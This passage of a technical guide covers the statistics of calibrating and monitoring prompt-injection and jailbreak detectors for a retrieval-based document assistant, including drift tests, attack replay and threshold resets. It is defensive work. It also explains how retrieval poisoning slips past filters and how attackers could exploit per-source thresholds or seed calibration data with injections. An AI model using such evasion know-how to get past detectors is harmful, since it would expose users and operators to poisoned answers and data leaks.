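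interval = [p + z²/(2m) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/m + z²/(4m²))] / (1 + z²/m)

| Attacks caught | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 100% | 70% to 100% |
| 14 of 19 | 74% | 51% to 88% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| 450 of 500 | 90% | 87% to 92% |

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/m), relies on a normal approximation that works badly here. For nine catches out of nine, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred examples.

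The row with 19 attacks corresponds to one of the twelve families in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests. MTK caught 14 of that family's 19 prompts on Llama-2 and 13 on Llama-3, a difference that is no evidence that the detector works better with one model than the other. The company's monthly samples are also small. If the 55 usable attacks fall evenly into six families, each family gets about nine, and a detector that catches all nine could still miss nearly a third of that family's attacks in general.

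More families also make it more likely that at least one interval misses the true rate. For twelve independent 95% intervals, the chance is 46%. A surprising result for one family is a reason to collect more of its attacks before changing the detector.

These intervals treat the threshold as fixed and account only for sampling error in the attacks. Tong and colleagues' NP-ROC band also accounts for uncertainty in the threshold. For each threshold, the band gives an upper limit on the false-positive rate and a range for the detection rate. An operator can use it to see whether one detector is clearly better than another at the permitted false-positive rate. Computing the band requires attacks and benign examples that weren't used to train the detector.

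### When examples come in groups

The formulas above all assume independent examples. Tong and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of their method, and it often doesn't hold for a company's documents. Ten chunks from one German manual share a language, a subject and a layout, so if one scores unusually high, the others probably will too. The operator therefore learns less from them than from ten chunks from ten documents.

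A common approximation gives the number of independent examples that would be equally informative:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of chunks per document, and ρ measures how strongly chunks from the same document agree on whether they exceed the threshold, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. With 2,000 chunks from 200 documents and ρ = 0.3, the effective number of chunks is about 540, which widens the range for a 1% target from 0.6–1.5% to roughly 0.3–2%.

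Accounting for repeated sampling of the same item can more than triple the standard error, according to *evalci* (2026), a software library for evaluation statistics that draws on *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Tripling the standard error is equivalent to losing eight-ninths of the examples.

Variants of one attack cause the same problem. In the public data that Tehabsim and colleagues used, all 500 SAA prompts contained the same harmful request and differed mainly in their suffixes, so they couldn't show whether MTK's misses depended on that request. The researchers therefore built 850 new prompts, each with a different request. MTK's detection rate on these was 11.2% for Llama-2 and 0.7% for Llama-3, close to the original 11.4% and 0.2%, so the choice of request didn't explain the misses.

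All 850 attack prompts were built the same way. Without the suffixes, MTK caught 93.5% of the same requests on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3. A narrow interval around 11.2% therefore describes this construction well but gives almost no information about attacks built differently.

Resampling by group, often called a cluster bootstrap, produces more honest intervals:

1. Give each benign chunk the identifier of its document, and give each attack the identifier of the original from which someone made it.
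2. Draw documents at random with replacement until there are as many as in the real set. Include every chunk from each document, and include them again if the document comes up twice.
3. Calculate the threshold from this new benign set.
4. Draw the original attacks in the same way, with all their variants, and calculate the detection rate at the new threshold.
5. Repeat the process 1,000 times or more and take the middle 95% of the results.

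Kumar and Sahaym had 40 test questions and ran each one five times. They resampled by question, keeping all five runs together, because the runs retrieved nearly the same documents. To compare two defences, they used the same resampled questions for both and calculated an interval for the difference. An operator can compare an old threshold with a new one in the same way.

Resampling can't make up for having few groups. In one of Kumar and Sahaym's tests, the lists TrustRAG screened contained only about 21 clean passages, from 14 questions. TrustRAG removed 9.5% of them, with an interval of 0% to 28.6%. Resampling is also unreliable when the threshold is one of the two or three highest scores, because it can't produce a benign score higher than those already in the set.

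Collecting chunks from more documents is better. Taking one random chunk per document brings the data much closer to the independence that the beta formula requires, but gives long documents too little weight. The operator can correct this by choosing documents in proportion to the number of their chunks in the traffic.

### Labelling fewer examples

The easiest way to reduce labeling is to label only the chunks whose scores affect the threshold. Suppose the company draws 20,000 recent chunks from different documents and wants to keep the false-positive rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Under the Neyman-Pearson rule, the threshold is the 13th-highest benign score. A reviewer can sort the chunks by score, read from the top and stop at the 13th benign one. With about two attacks expected in the sample, the reviewer would read roughly 15 chunks instead of 20,000.

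This shortcut works because attacks are rare enough for the unread chunks to count as benign. It also depends heavily on correct labels for the highest-scoring chunks, so a second person should read those. The labels are of limited use for another detector, which will probably give its highest scores to different chunks.

Stratified sampling extends this idea to estimating how many attacks the detector misses. The operator divides the traffic into score bands, reads a random sample from each and adds up the results:

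estimated attacks = Σ (chunks in the band × share of attacks in its sample)

Suppose the detector misses ten attacks a day, and eight of them are among the 10,000 chunks just below the threshold. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged chunks would contain 0.01 missed attacks on average, while 1,000 from that band would contain 0.8. Stratification greatly improves the odds of finding a missed attack, but a reviewer would still find less than one on average in a full day of reading. Stratification wouldn't help with misses like those in Biswas's study, which scored about the same as ordinary text.

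The method assumes that people read a random sample of chunks from every band. Its estimates can also be unstable. If someone reads 100 chunks from a band of 900,000 and finds one attack, that chunk adds 9,000 attacks to the estimate.

Active testing uses a second model to predict where a label would reduce the uncertainty most, and gives those examples a higher chance of being selected for people to label. This selection alone would make the estimate mostly describe the difficult examples, so the calculation divides each result by its chance of selection. An example with a 1 in 50 chance therefore counts as 50. A poor second model makes the estimate noisier but not biased, provided that the operator knows these chances and none of them is zero.

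Prediction-powered inference uses a cheap automatic judge for every example and people for a random sample. It then corrects the judge's average by its average error on that sample:

estimate = judge's average on all examples + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample

Suppose a language model judges 10,000 flagged chunks and labels 10% of them as attacks. A person checks 400 at random and finds that the model wrongly labeled ten as attacks and missed two real ones. The correction is (2 − 10)/400, or −2 percentage points, so the estimated share of attacks is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 6.2% to 9.8%. The 400 human labels alone would have given an interval of 5.3% to 10.7%, and matching the narrower interval would have taken about 890 human labels.

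The correction is valid only if the 400 chunks are a random sample of the same 10,000 and the human labels are right. A sample from last month or another source may not include the errors the judge makes now. An inaccurate judge only widens the interval, but rare errors are a problem because the 400 chunks may contain none of the injections the judge misses.

These methods estimate a rate for a pool of existing examples, so they can't account for attack techniques missing from that pool. Tehabsim and colleagues likewise note that their intervals cover only the attack families they tested. With 50 attacks from each of six families, for example, better sampling can narrow the six intervals, but the detection rate for a seventh family remains unknown.

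## Deciding when to re-evaluate

Operators cannot relabel a validation set every day. The company with the document assistant is due for a new check when someone changes the system, the detector's scores move unexpectedly, or enough time has passed for attacks to have changed.

### Changes to the system

The company usually knows about its own changes in advance, so it can test them in two ways before they go live. Benign calibration measures the false-positive rate on fresh benign chunks. Attack replay runs the stored attacks through the system again and counts how many the detector catches.

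| Change | Benign calibration | Attack replay |
|---|---|---|
| New source | Yes, on chunks from that source | Yes, with attacks placed in its documents |
| New chunking | Yes | Yes, starting from the original documents |
| New embedding model | Yes, on the chunks the new index returns | Yes if the detector uses embeddings or compares results, otherwise only to see which attacks the index still retrieves |
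| Different top-k or search settings | Yes, on the chunks the search now returns | Same as for a new embedding model |
| Updated detector | Yes | Yes, including the frozen core |
| Newly reported attack family | No | Yes, with examples of that family |

A new threshold also changes the detection rate. If the scoring has not changed, the company can find the new rate by comparing the stored attack scores with the new threshold.

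A new source may need only a new threshold. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Its score is the share of a smaller model's suggested tokens that the main model accepts. On clean inputs, the score averaged about 0.68 for news summaries and 0.83 for school maths problems, but inputs with a trigger averaged far below both. In contrast, the perplexity filter that Kumar and Sahaym refitted to financial text missed all the poison even with a new threshold. The company can find out whether a new threshold is enough only by running an attack replay.

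If the detector screens users' prompts, opening the assistant to new users is also a reason to recalibrate. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared samples of 1,000 English prompts from WildChat using MAUVE, a similarity score where values near 0 mean a large difference. The average score was 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, but 0.05 between places such as California and Tokyo. They didn't test an attack detector, so the effect on false alarms is unknown.

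### Flag rates and score quantiles

Between these changes, the company can monitor the scores that the detector already produces for every chunk. The simplest measure is the flag rate, the share of chunks that the detector flags. Because attacks are rare, this nearly equals the false-positive rate.

The company should calculate the flag rate separately for each source. Suppose tickets supply 100,000 of the million daily chunks, and their flag rate doubles from 1% to 2%. The overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.1%, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation.

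Score quantiles can show a shift before the flag rate does. Suppose the threshold is 0.80, and the 95th percentile of ticket scores rises from 0.40 to 0.65 while the flag rate goes from 1% to 1.2%. Few more tickets cross the threshold, but many now score closer to it. Quantiles also help with small sources and strict thresholds. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, a source with 2,000 chunks a day produces about two flags, too few to show a trend, but 100 of its chunks score above the 95th percentile.

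### Tests that compare old and new inputs

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two whole sets of scores. For every possible score s, it takes the share of old scores at or below s and the share of new ones, then finds the largest gap:

D = maximum over s of |old share at or below s − new share at or below s|

If 90% of the old scores and 80% of the new ones are at or below 0.2, and the gap is no larger at any other score, D is 0.10. With n scores in each set, D is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). That threshold is 0.19 for 100 scores and 0.06 for 1,000, so a D of 0.10 is significant with 1,000 scores in each set but not with 100.

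The KS test is weak at detecting changes at the top of the score scale, where thresholds lie. If the flag rate doubles from 1% to 2% and nothing else changes, the KS statistic D is about 0.01, which is significant only with about 37,000 scores in each set. Comparing the two flag rates directly requires only about 1,100 scores in each set. The KS test is more useful when the whole distribution shifts.

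It also works on only one list of numbers at a time. For embeddings, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of drift monitoring, describes running it on each dimension separately. With 384 dimensions, some will look different by chance, so the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by 384. An alternative, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares all dimensions at once. In one experiment in *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023), MMD falsely detected a change between sets of documents.

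The company could also train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. It could take 1,000 old and 1,000 new chunks, train the classifier on half of each and test it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time and will rarely exceed 53% by chance. An accuracy of 60% means that the inputs differ. The classifier also ranks the chunks by how new they look, so a person can start with those that look newest.

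*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared these methods on images. Running KS tests on the monitored model's outputs worked best overall, and a detector's scores are already available for this. The classifier that separates old data from new did badly with 100 examples or fewer. With 1,000 images, the KS tests on model outputs detected 84% of shifts that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected a tenth of them. A new source that supplies a tenth of the traffic would be similarly hard to spot unless the company tests each source separately.

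More recently, Leong (2026) tested a drift monitor on text in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, comparing the latest 100 or 200 scores from a safety classifier with a fixed reference set. In 87% of trials, the monitor raised an alarm after the traffic changed and raised none on matching traffic that didn't change. With the 100-score window, detection took about 40 prompts on average. But the new traffic was mostly harmful prompts, a much easier change to detect than one attack in 10,000 chunks. False alarms also became 5.4 times as common on mixed traffic unless Leong recalibrated the monitor, so a drift alarm's own threshold can go stale too.

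### False alarms from daily testing

When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20, so a company that runs it daily should expect about 18 false alarms a year. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes this problem and proposes a monitor based on betting. The operator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. While the claim is true, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues.

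Farran's monitor compares predictions with actual outcomes, so it needs labels when used on an attack detector. Leong ran a betting test on scores alone, but had to estimate their normal average, so the test's guarantee no longer strictly held.

False alarms also depend on the measure and the amount of data. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that never changed. The population stability index (PSI), a common industry measure that compares histograms, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. The KS test raised false alarms on an average of less than one day at every batch size. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed tables show the same number of KS alarms with and without it.

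### Significant but harmless shifts

With enough data, almost any difference is statistically significant. If the company compares two days of a million scores each, the KS test detects a gap of 0.2 percentage points. The difference between Monday's questions and Sunday's could easily be larger.

Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift between the training and test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes lean slightly differently in the two sets. The probability of such a difference arising by chance was below one in a billion, but it did no noticeable harm to the digit classifier.

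Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, try to flag only harmful shifts. They sample many slightly different versions of a model's last layer and raise an alarm when some version disagrees with the deployed model unusually often. They tested this on images and medical records. The method is less promising for attacks, because an attack that every version classifies as safe causes no disagreement. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites proofs that no method can predict with certainty, from unlabelled data alone, whether a model has got worse. A method that uses only unlabelled data has to assume something about the kind of shift.

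The company should therefore base its alarms on the size of a change. For example, it could investigate any source whose flag rate stays above 1.5% for two days when the target is 1%. These figures are a matter of judgement, but they relate directly to how many false alarms staff can handle.

Someone then has to read a few chunks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the examples that the classifier most confidently identifies as new and checking whether the monitored model gets them right. If the detector has wrongly flagged one of 50 such chunks, the shift is probably harmless. If it has wrongly flagged ten, the company should recalibrate, though the error rate on these chunks will overstate the average because they are the most unusual.

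### Attacks that leave the scores unchanged

A more serious problem is that new attacks can have almost no effect on any of these measures. In Biswas's tests, the attacks that detectors missed scored about the same as ordinary text. Suppose the company's detector receives 900 extra attacks like that in a day, nine times the usual total, and misses them all:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
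| Attacks | 100 | 1,000 |
| Missed attacks | 10 | 910 |
| Flag rate | 1.009% | 1.008% |

The upper quantiles hardly move either. The KS test won't detect the change, because adding 900 chunks to a million can't shift any cumulative share by more than 0.09 percentage points, less than half the gap needed for detection. A text classifier might detect the attacks if they share unusual wording, but a random sample of 1,000 chunks would contain only about one attack.

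A steady flag rate is good evidence that the false-positive rate hasn't changed, but it provides almost no evidence about the miss rate, so the company needs to review attacks on a regular schedule even when every monitored metric is steady.

### Setting a review interval

The miss rate that Piet and colleagues measured for an unchanged detector rose by 5.3 percentage points in nine months, or about 0.6 points a month. If the company will tolerate a rise of one point:

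review interval = tolerated rise / monthly drift = 1 / 0.59 ≈ 1.7 months

That is about seven weeks. The final miss rate could easily have been 4% or 7%, so the answer could be anywhere from six to ten weeks. It also depends on the threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector missed only 2.5% of jailbreaks in the last month, so the same tolerance would have lasted at least three and a half months.

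This calculation gives only a starting value. It draws a straight line between two points, although attacks may change little for months and then a lot in a week. The 2023 data also leave out attackers who try to evade the detector.

The estimate fails completely when a new technique arrives suddenly. Suppose a new technique makes up 5% of attacks from its first day, and the detector catches 12% of those attacks, roughly what Piet and colleagues found for GCG and AutoDAN. The overall miss rate would rise that day by more than four points. If reviews happen every seven weeks, the next one would be three and a half weeks away on average.

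The company also can't expect one review to confirm a one-point rise in the miss rate. Distinguishing a 5% miss rate from 6% takes about 4,000 attacks in each review, and the company collects fewer than 100 in seven weeks. With that few, the miss rate would have to rise from 5% to about 14% for the difference to be significant. After several reviews, the company can pool the results and replace the 0.6 points with its own drift rate.

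For gradual drift, accurate labels may matter more than a short interval. Piet and colleagues retrained a detector at different intervals, starting from one week of labelled data. These are its detection rates at a 0.3% false-positive rate:

| Labels used for retraining | Weekly | Monthly | Every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| The detector's own decisions | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.5% |

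The detector caught 95.5% without retraining, so the bottom-right result is no improvement. Each figure comes from a single run, but when the labels were correct, it made little difference whether the period was one week or two months.

### Replaying known attacks

Scheduled replay requires almost no labeling work because the company already knows that the inputs are attacks. Every week, software inserts them into a test copy of the system, submits the questions they target, and records whether the retriever returns each attack and whether the detector flags it. The test copy has to be separate from the live system, or an employee could receive a poisoned answer.

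Suppose the detector caught 450 of 500 attacks last week and catches 420 of the same 500 this week. Because the attacks are the same, differences between samples can't explain any of the drop, so something in the system has changed. It could be an update that the supplier didn't announce or a new chunk length that cuts off the end of a document. Looking at the 30 newly missed attacks will usually show the cause.

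Replaying stored attacks can't reveal new techniques, because the stored set doesn't include them. The replayed detection rate could stay at 90% for a year while the real detection rate falls.

### Auditing unflagged inputs

To find unknown attacks, the company could read a random sample of the chunks that the detector didn't flag. If a share q of the unflagged chunks are missed attacks, a sample of n chunks contains n × q of them on average. By the rule of three, the company would need to read about 3/q chunks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

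The table also includes a chat service with the same proportion of jailbreaks as Piet and colleagues found in their WildChat sample, 54 in about 19,700 prompts. The table is based on a 1% false-positive rate and the earlier reading times of thirty seconds per chunk and two minutes per prompt.

| Traffic | Share of attacks missed | Missed attacks per 1,000 read | Reading for a 95% chance of finding one |
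|---|---|---|---|
| Company's chunks | 10% | 0.01 | 300,000 chunks, 2,500 hours |
| Company's chunks | 100% | 0.1 | 30,000 chunks, 250 hours |
| Chat prompts | 10% | 0.28 | 11,000 prompts, 360 hours |
| Chat prompts | 50% | 1.4 | 2,200 prompts, 70 hours |

If the company audited 300 unflagged chunks a month, it would find a missed attack about once every 27 years. Even if the detector caught nothing, finding one would take almost three years on average. An audit of 300 chunks that finds no attacks shows only that missed attacks probably make up less than 1% of unflagged chunks, which could still be nearly 10,000 a day.

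A small random audit can expose a surge of attacks or a mistake in the labelling rules, and the audited chunks can go into the benign calibration set. Prediction-powered inference can get a little more information from the audit by combining its human labels with model predictions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends this technique to continuous monitoring. Its method raises an alarm only when the error rate has clearly risen by more than a set tolerance. It is better suited to monitoring false alarms than missed attacks, because a small human-labelled sample rarely contains missed attacks.

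It is more productive to look where an attack has had an effect. The automated jailbreak test that Piet and colleagues built examines only prompts that drew a harmful answer. Of their detector's misses, 57% had drawn one, and the test could find three-quarters of those. It also did better on new techniques:

| Attacks that drew a harmful answer | Caught by the detector | Caught by the test |
|---|---|---|
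| GCG | 14% | 79% |
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |

The test had a false-positive rate of 1%, so a person still needs to check what it finds. It also works only for jailbreaks. For injections, the company could review unexpected tool actions, such as an email that nobody asked the assistant to send.

### Using incident reports

Employees who report a strange answer may have found an attack that the detector missed. The company should save the retrieved chunks, their scores and the versions of the index and detector, because rebuilding the index may destroy the evidence. If someone confirms an attack, the company should treat it as a newly reported family, write variants and replay them without waiting for the next review.

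Nobody can calculate a miss rate from the number of reports, because the number of unreported attacks is unknown. An employee will easily notice an attack that makes the model answer in emoji, but may never notice one that puts a false figure in a summary. A month without reports is therefore weak evidence that the detector is working.

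## Resetting the threshold after a data change, step by step

When a data change calls for a new threshold, the order of the work matters. An operator who computes the threshold before the new index exists will use the wrong chunks, and one who sets the acceptance limits after seeing the results will be tempted to fit them to the results. The order below is a suggestion that combines steps from several studies, none of which tested all of it:

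1. Build the new index beside the old one, which stays live.
2. Write down the limits that the new setup has to meet.
3. Run logged questions through both indices.
4. Sample the chunks that reach the detector, source by source.
5. Screen the sample for attacks.
6. Measure the false-positive rate at the old threshold.
7. Compute the new threshold.
8. Insert the attack set into the new corpus, embed it again and check which attacks the search still returns.
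9. Measure the detection rate for each family on held-out attacks.
10. Accept the change, reject it or roll it back, and record the threshold together with the data and index versions.

### The old threshold on the new index

Suppose the company connects its ticketing system, and the assistant retrieves ten chunks per question. The detector's score has no upper limit. Scores of harmless chunks from the old sources follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the current threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them, and it catches 90% of attacks. The numbers in this example are invented.

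The company runs 10,000 of last month's questions through both indices. In the new one, 30% of the retrieved chunks come from tickets. That share will probably be higher after launch, because employees had little reason to ask about tickets the assistant couldn't read, so the company should measure it again then. If the detector compares search results with one another, it also has to rescore the old documents.

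The company then samples 2,000 chunks from the old sources and 2,000 from tickets, each from a different document. At the old threshold, the detector flags 20 of the first group and 120 of the second, or 1% and 6%. The pooled rate has to reflect the traffic:

pooled false-positive rate = 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 6% = 2.5%

Dividing all 140 flagged chunks by 4,000 would give 3.5%, which is too high because tickets make up half of the sample but only 30% of the traffic. At a million chunks a day, false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to 25,000.

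If false alarms are independent, the share of questions that lose at least one harmless chunk rises from about 10% to 22%:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^10 = 9.6%

1 − (1 − 0.025)^10 = 22.4%

For a question whose ten chunks all come from tickets, the chance of losing at least one is 46%.

### Attacks hidden in the benign sample

Before computing a new threshold, someone reads the 140 flagged chunks, which takes about 70 minutes at thirty seconds each. The other 3,860 don't need to be read yet, because the new threshold will be higher than the old one.

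Skipping this step can do a lot of damage. Suppose the company calibrated on 2,000 chunks from its old sources without reading any, and some were attacks that score like those in its attack set:

| Hidden attacks among 2,000 chunks | Threshold | Real false-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 1% | 90% |
| 2 | 2.36 | 0.9% | 89% |
| 10 | 2.53 | 0.6% | 86% |
| 20 | 2.84 | 0.2% | 78% |
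| 40 | 3.63 | 0.01% | 49% |

Each high-scoring attack displaces a harmless chunk from the top 20, which raises the threshold. Nobody is likely to complain, because the only visible effect is fewer false alarms.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a limit on the resulting false-positive rate. With n₁ hidden attacks among n₀ benign examples, and a share D of those attacks above the threshold on average, it amounts to:

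false-positive rate ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (D − α)

For ten hidden attacks, this is 0.01 − (10/1,991) × (0.86 − 0.01), or about 0.6%, which matches the table.

They also tested the effect on six image datasets, using ordinary photographs as the normal class and images from other collections as outliers. The target false-positive rate was 1%:

| Outliers in the calibration set | False-positive rate | Detection compared with a clean set | Detection after labelling the top 50 scores | False-positive rate after deleting top scores unread |
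|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | about 86% | about 100% | 1.7% |
| 3% | 0.5% | about 65% | about 98% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 0.4% | about 51% | about 91% | 3.6% |

Labelling the 50 highest-scoring examples restored most of the lost detection. Fifty examples chosen at random were too few to set a 1% threshold. Deleting the highest scores without checking the images made the new threshold too low, because it removed unusual but normal images as well as outliers.

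These results assume that outliers usually score higher than normal examples and that nobody chose the outliers to cause harm. An attacker could break the second assumption by filing tickets full of obvious injections just before a recalibration. At the company's usual rate of 1 attack in 10,000, a sample of 4,000 would probably contain none, but the rate in a source that outsiders can write to is unknown until someone checks it. Attacks that score like ordinary text are harder to find, though a few of them hardly move the threshold.

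### One threshold or one per source

Suppose all 140 flagged chunks turn out to be harmless. To compute one threshold for the whole index, the company gives each chunk a weight equal to its source's share of the traffic divided by its share of the sample:

weight of an old-source chunk = 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4

weight of a ticket chunk = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

It sorts the chunks by score and adds up their weights from the top until they reach 40, which is 1% of the total. In the example, this happens at a score of 2.72. About 6 old-source chunks and 51 tickets score at least that high. Without the weights, the threshold would be about 2.87, where the real false-positive rate is only 0.7% and the detector catches 77% of attacks instead of 81%.

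Alternatively, the company could leave the old sources at 2.33 and give tickets their own threshold of 3.10, which only 1% of harmless tickets reach.

| | Old threshold | One new threshold | One per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for old sources | 2.33 | 2.72 | 2.33 |
| Threshold for tickets | 2.33 | 2.72 | 3.10 |
| False-positive rate, old sources | 1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| False-positive rate, tickets | 6% | 2.6% | 1% |
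| Pooled false-positive rate | 2.5% | 1% | 1% |
| Detection if 30% of attacks are in tickets | 90% | 81% | 84% |
| Detection if all attacks are in tickets | 90% | 81% | 69% |

Separate thresholds spread the false alarms evenly and catch slightly more attacks, as long as attackers use each source in proportion to its traffic. But an attacker who learns that tickets have the more lenient threshold can send every attack through tickets, and the detector then catches only 69% of them. With a single threshold, moving the attacks to tickets gains the attacker nothing in this example.

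The table assumes that an injection gets the same score in a ticket as in any other document. If ticket wording raised the scores of attacks as much as it raises the scores of harmless chunks, the detector would still catch 90% of ticket attacks at 3.10. The company can check this only by scoring the same attacks in both kinds of document.

Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, propose a check for whether one threshold suits every source. They evaluated their own company's detector on 16 public datasets with 12,111 examples and chose one threshold that kept the pooled false-positive rate at 1%. The check then finds, for each dataset, the threshold that would give 1% on that dataset alone, and measures how widely these thresholds spread around the common one:

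spread = standard deviation of (source's own threshold − common threshold)

In the company's example, the two differences are −0.39 and +0.38, so the spread is about 0.39. That number is hard to interpret by itself because the same gap in scores may contain many harmless chunks or very few. The false-positive rates at the common threshold, 0.3% and 2.6%, show the problem more clearly.

Goehausen and Sousa found similar differences. Their common threshold flagged 1.4% of one set of harmless prompts and 2.7% of another set whose harmless prompts had suspicious wording. On BIPIA, a set of 125 examples of injections in outside text, a threshold chosen for that set alone raised F1 from 80.2% to 91.9% with no false alarms, so the common threshold was needlessly strict there. They warn that such comparisons overstate the detector's performance because they chose and scored the threshold on the same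 examples. The evaluation also omits attacks stored in a retrieval index, so it supports the general point about sources better than any prediction for the company.

A single threshold is safer when outsiders can write to a source, such as customer tickets. Separate thresholds make more sense when only trusted staff can add documents to the source with the more lenient threshold. Even then, the company should set a minimum detection rate for each source, so that a noisy source's threshold can't rise without limit.

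### Testing the attacks in the new index

The company next inserts 500 held-out attacks into copies of documents from every source and processes the copies with the live chunking and embedding software. It runs the question that each attack targets and checks whether the search returns the chunk with the attack intact. Suppose 400 pass. The other 100 don't count towards the detection rate, but the company keeps them because the search may return them intact after the next rebuild.

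Results from Kumar and Sahaym show how much this check can matter. They changed poisoned medical documents in two ways, and their own filter missed all of the changed documents that the search returned. One change removed the target question and padded the text to a normal length, and only 18% of those documents still came up in the search. The other planted a false fact in a real passage and matched its length to the corpus, and 96% still came up. What matters is how many get through both the search and the filter:

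share of attacks that reach the model = share retrieved × miss rate

The miss rate was 100% for both changes, but the second exposed the model to more than five times as many poisoned documents.

For the company's 400 retrieved attacks, the results at the old threshold and the new common one are:

| Attack family | Retrieved | Caught at 2.33 | Caught at 2.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to ignore earlier instructions | 100 | 99 | 97 |
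| False claims of authority | 100 | 97 | 92 |
| Planted false answers | 100 | 92 | 90 |
| Instructions that change the task | 100 | 72 | 45 |
| All families | 400 | 360 | 324 |

The attacks should not have been used to train the detector or choose the threshold. The quantile rule uses only benign scores, but the choice between one threshold and several also depends on detection rates. If the company compares five options on the same attacks and keeps the best, that option's measured detection rate will probably be a little too high. The company can avoid this by comparing the options on some of the attacks and testing the chosen one on the rest. For the same reason, it should measure the false-positive rate on a fresh benign sample.

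### Accepting, rejecting or rolling back

Suppose the company wrote these limits before it began:

| Limit | Result at 2.72 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled false-positive rate at most 1.5% on a fresh sample | 1.1% | Yes |
| No source above 3% | Tickets at 2.6% | Yes |
| At least 80% of attacks caught overall | 81% | Yes |
| At least 60% caught in every family | 45% for task-changing instructions | No |

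The company rejects the change. The detector caught 45 of 100 attacks, with a 95% interval of 36% to 55%, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the result. A separate threshold for tickets wouldn't help, because it would be even higher and miss more of these attacks. The company keeps using the old index, which has no tickets, while it looks for a better detector.

It could also have accepted more false alarms, but that decision should be made when the limits are set. Raising the permitted rate to 2.5% after seeing the table would mean choosing the limit to fit the result.

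If the new setup had met every limit, the company would have switched the index and the threshold together and kept the old pair ready. It would also have needed a rollback trigger, such as a flag rate above 1.5% for two days. A rollback would have to restore both parts, because using the old threshold on the new index would raise false alarms to 2.5%. If the company restored only the old index and kept the new threshold, the detector would catch only 81% of attacks while flagging 0.3% of harmless chunks, well below the company's allowed rate.

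The record of the change, including a rejected one, should contain:

- the threshold, the detector version and the date
- the index version, including the chunk length, embedding model, top-k and search settings
- the sources and their shares of the retrieved chunks
- the identifiers of the benign and attack examples
- the measured rates, the limits and the decision

The detector version belongs there because retraining can change how a detector performs at a given threshold. Goehausen and Sousa trained their detector five times, each time on a different four-fifths of the same data, and the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. That range covers almost half of the scale, though they describe it as tight clustering. The F1 scores differed by only 0.2 points, so several thresholds may have been almost equally good by that measure. An operator with a strict limit on false alarms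 still couldn't assume that a threshold of 0.65 would give the same false alarm rate in two versions.

Kumar and Sahaym's software also records the score, threshold and action for every document it screens. An operator can use this log to find out which threshold let a document through, even if the threshold has since changed.

### A threshold based on costs

An operator can also choose a threshold without a target false-positive rate, by comparing the cost of a missed attack with the cost of a false alarm. If a chunk has probability p of being an attack:

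expected cost of letting it through = p × cost of a miss

expected cost of flagging it = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Flagging an input and letting it through have equal expected harm when the probability that it is adversarial is p = 1/(1 + r), where r is the harm of a miss divided by the harm of a false alarm. The operator flags any input with a higher probability. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

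This rule requires calibrated probabilities. For example, about 5% of the chunks scored 0.05 should be attacks. Few detectors meet that requirement. Akinrele and Gowda point out that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, although rescaling their outputs can reduce this.

Even a calibrated detector gives the wrong probabilities when the share of attacks changes. Suppose someone trained it on equal numbers of attacks and benign chunks, and it gives a chunk a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. The company's traffic has odds of 1 to 9,999:

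real odds = 99 × 1/9,999 ≈ 0.01

The chunk has only about a 1% chance of being an attack, so at r = 20 the company should let it through and flag only chunks that score above about 0.998. This correction assumes that attacks and benign chunks otherwise look as they did in training, which may not be true of a new source.

The formula can also show the ratio that an existing threshold implies. In the invented example with bell curves, the original threshold of 2.33 makes sense only if a miss is about 1,500 times as bad as a false alarm. At r = 20, the best threshold would be about 3.5, and the detector would catch only 53% of attacks. Staff who find a ratio of 1,500 absurd should reconsider their 1% target, but those who expect a successful injection to leak customer data may find it reasonable.

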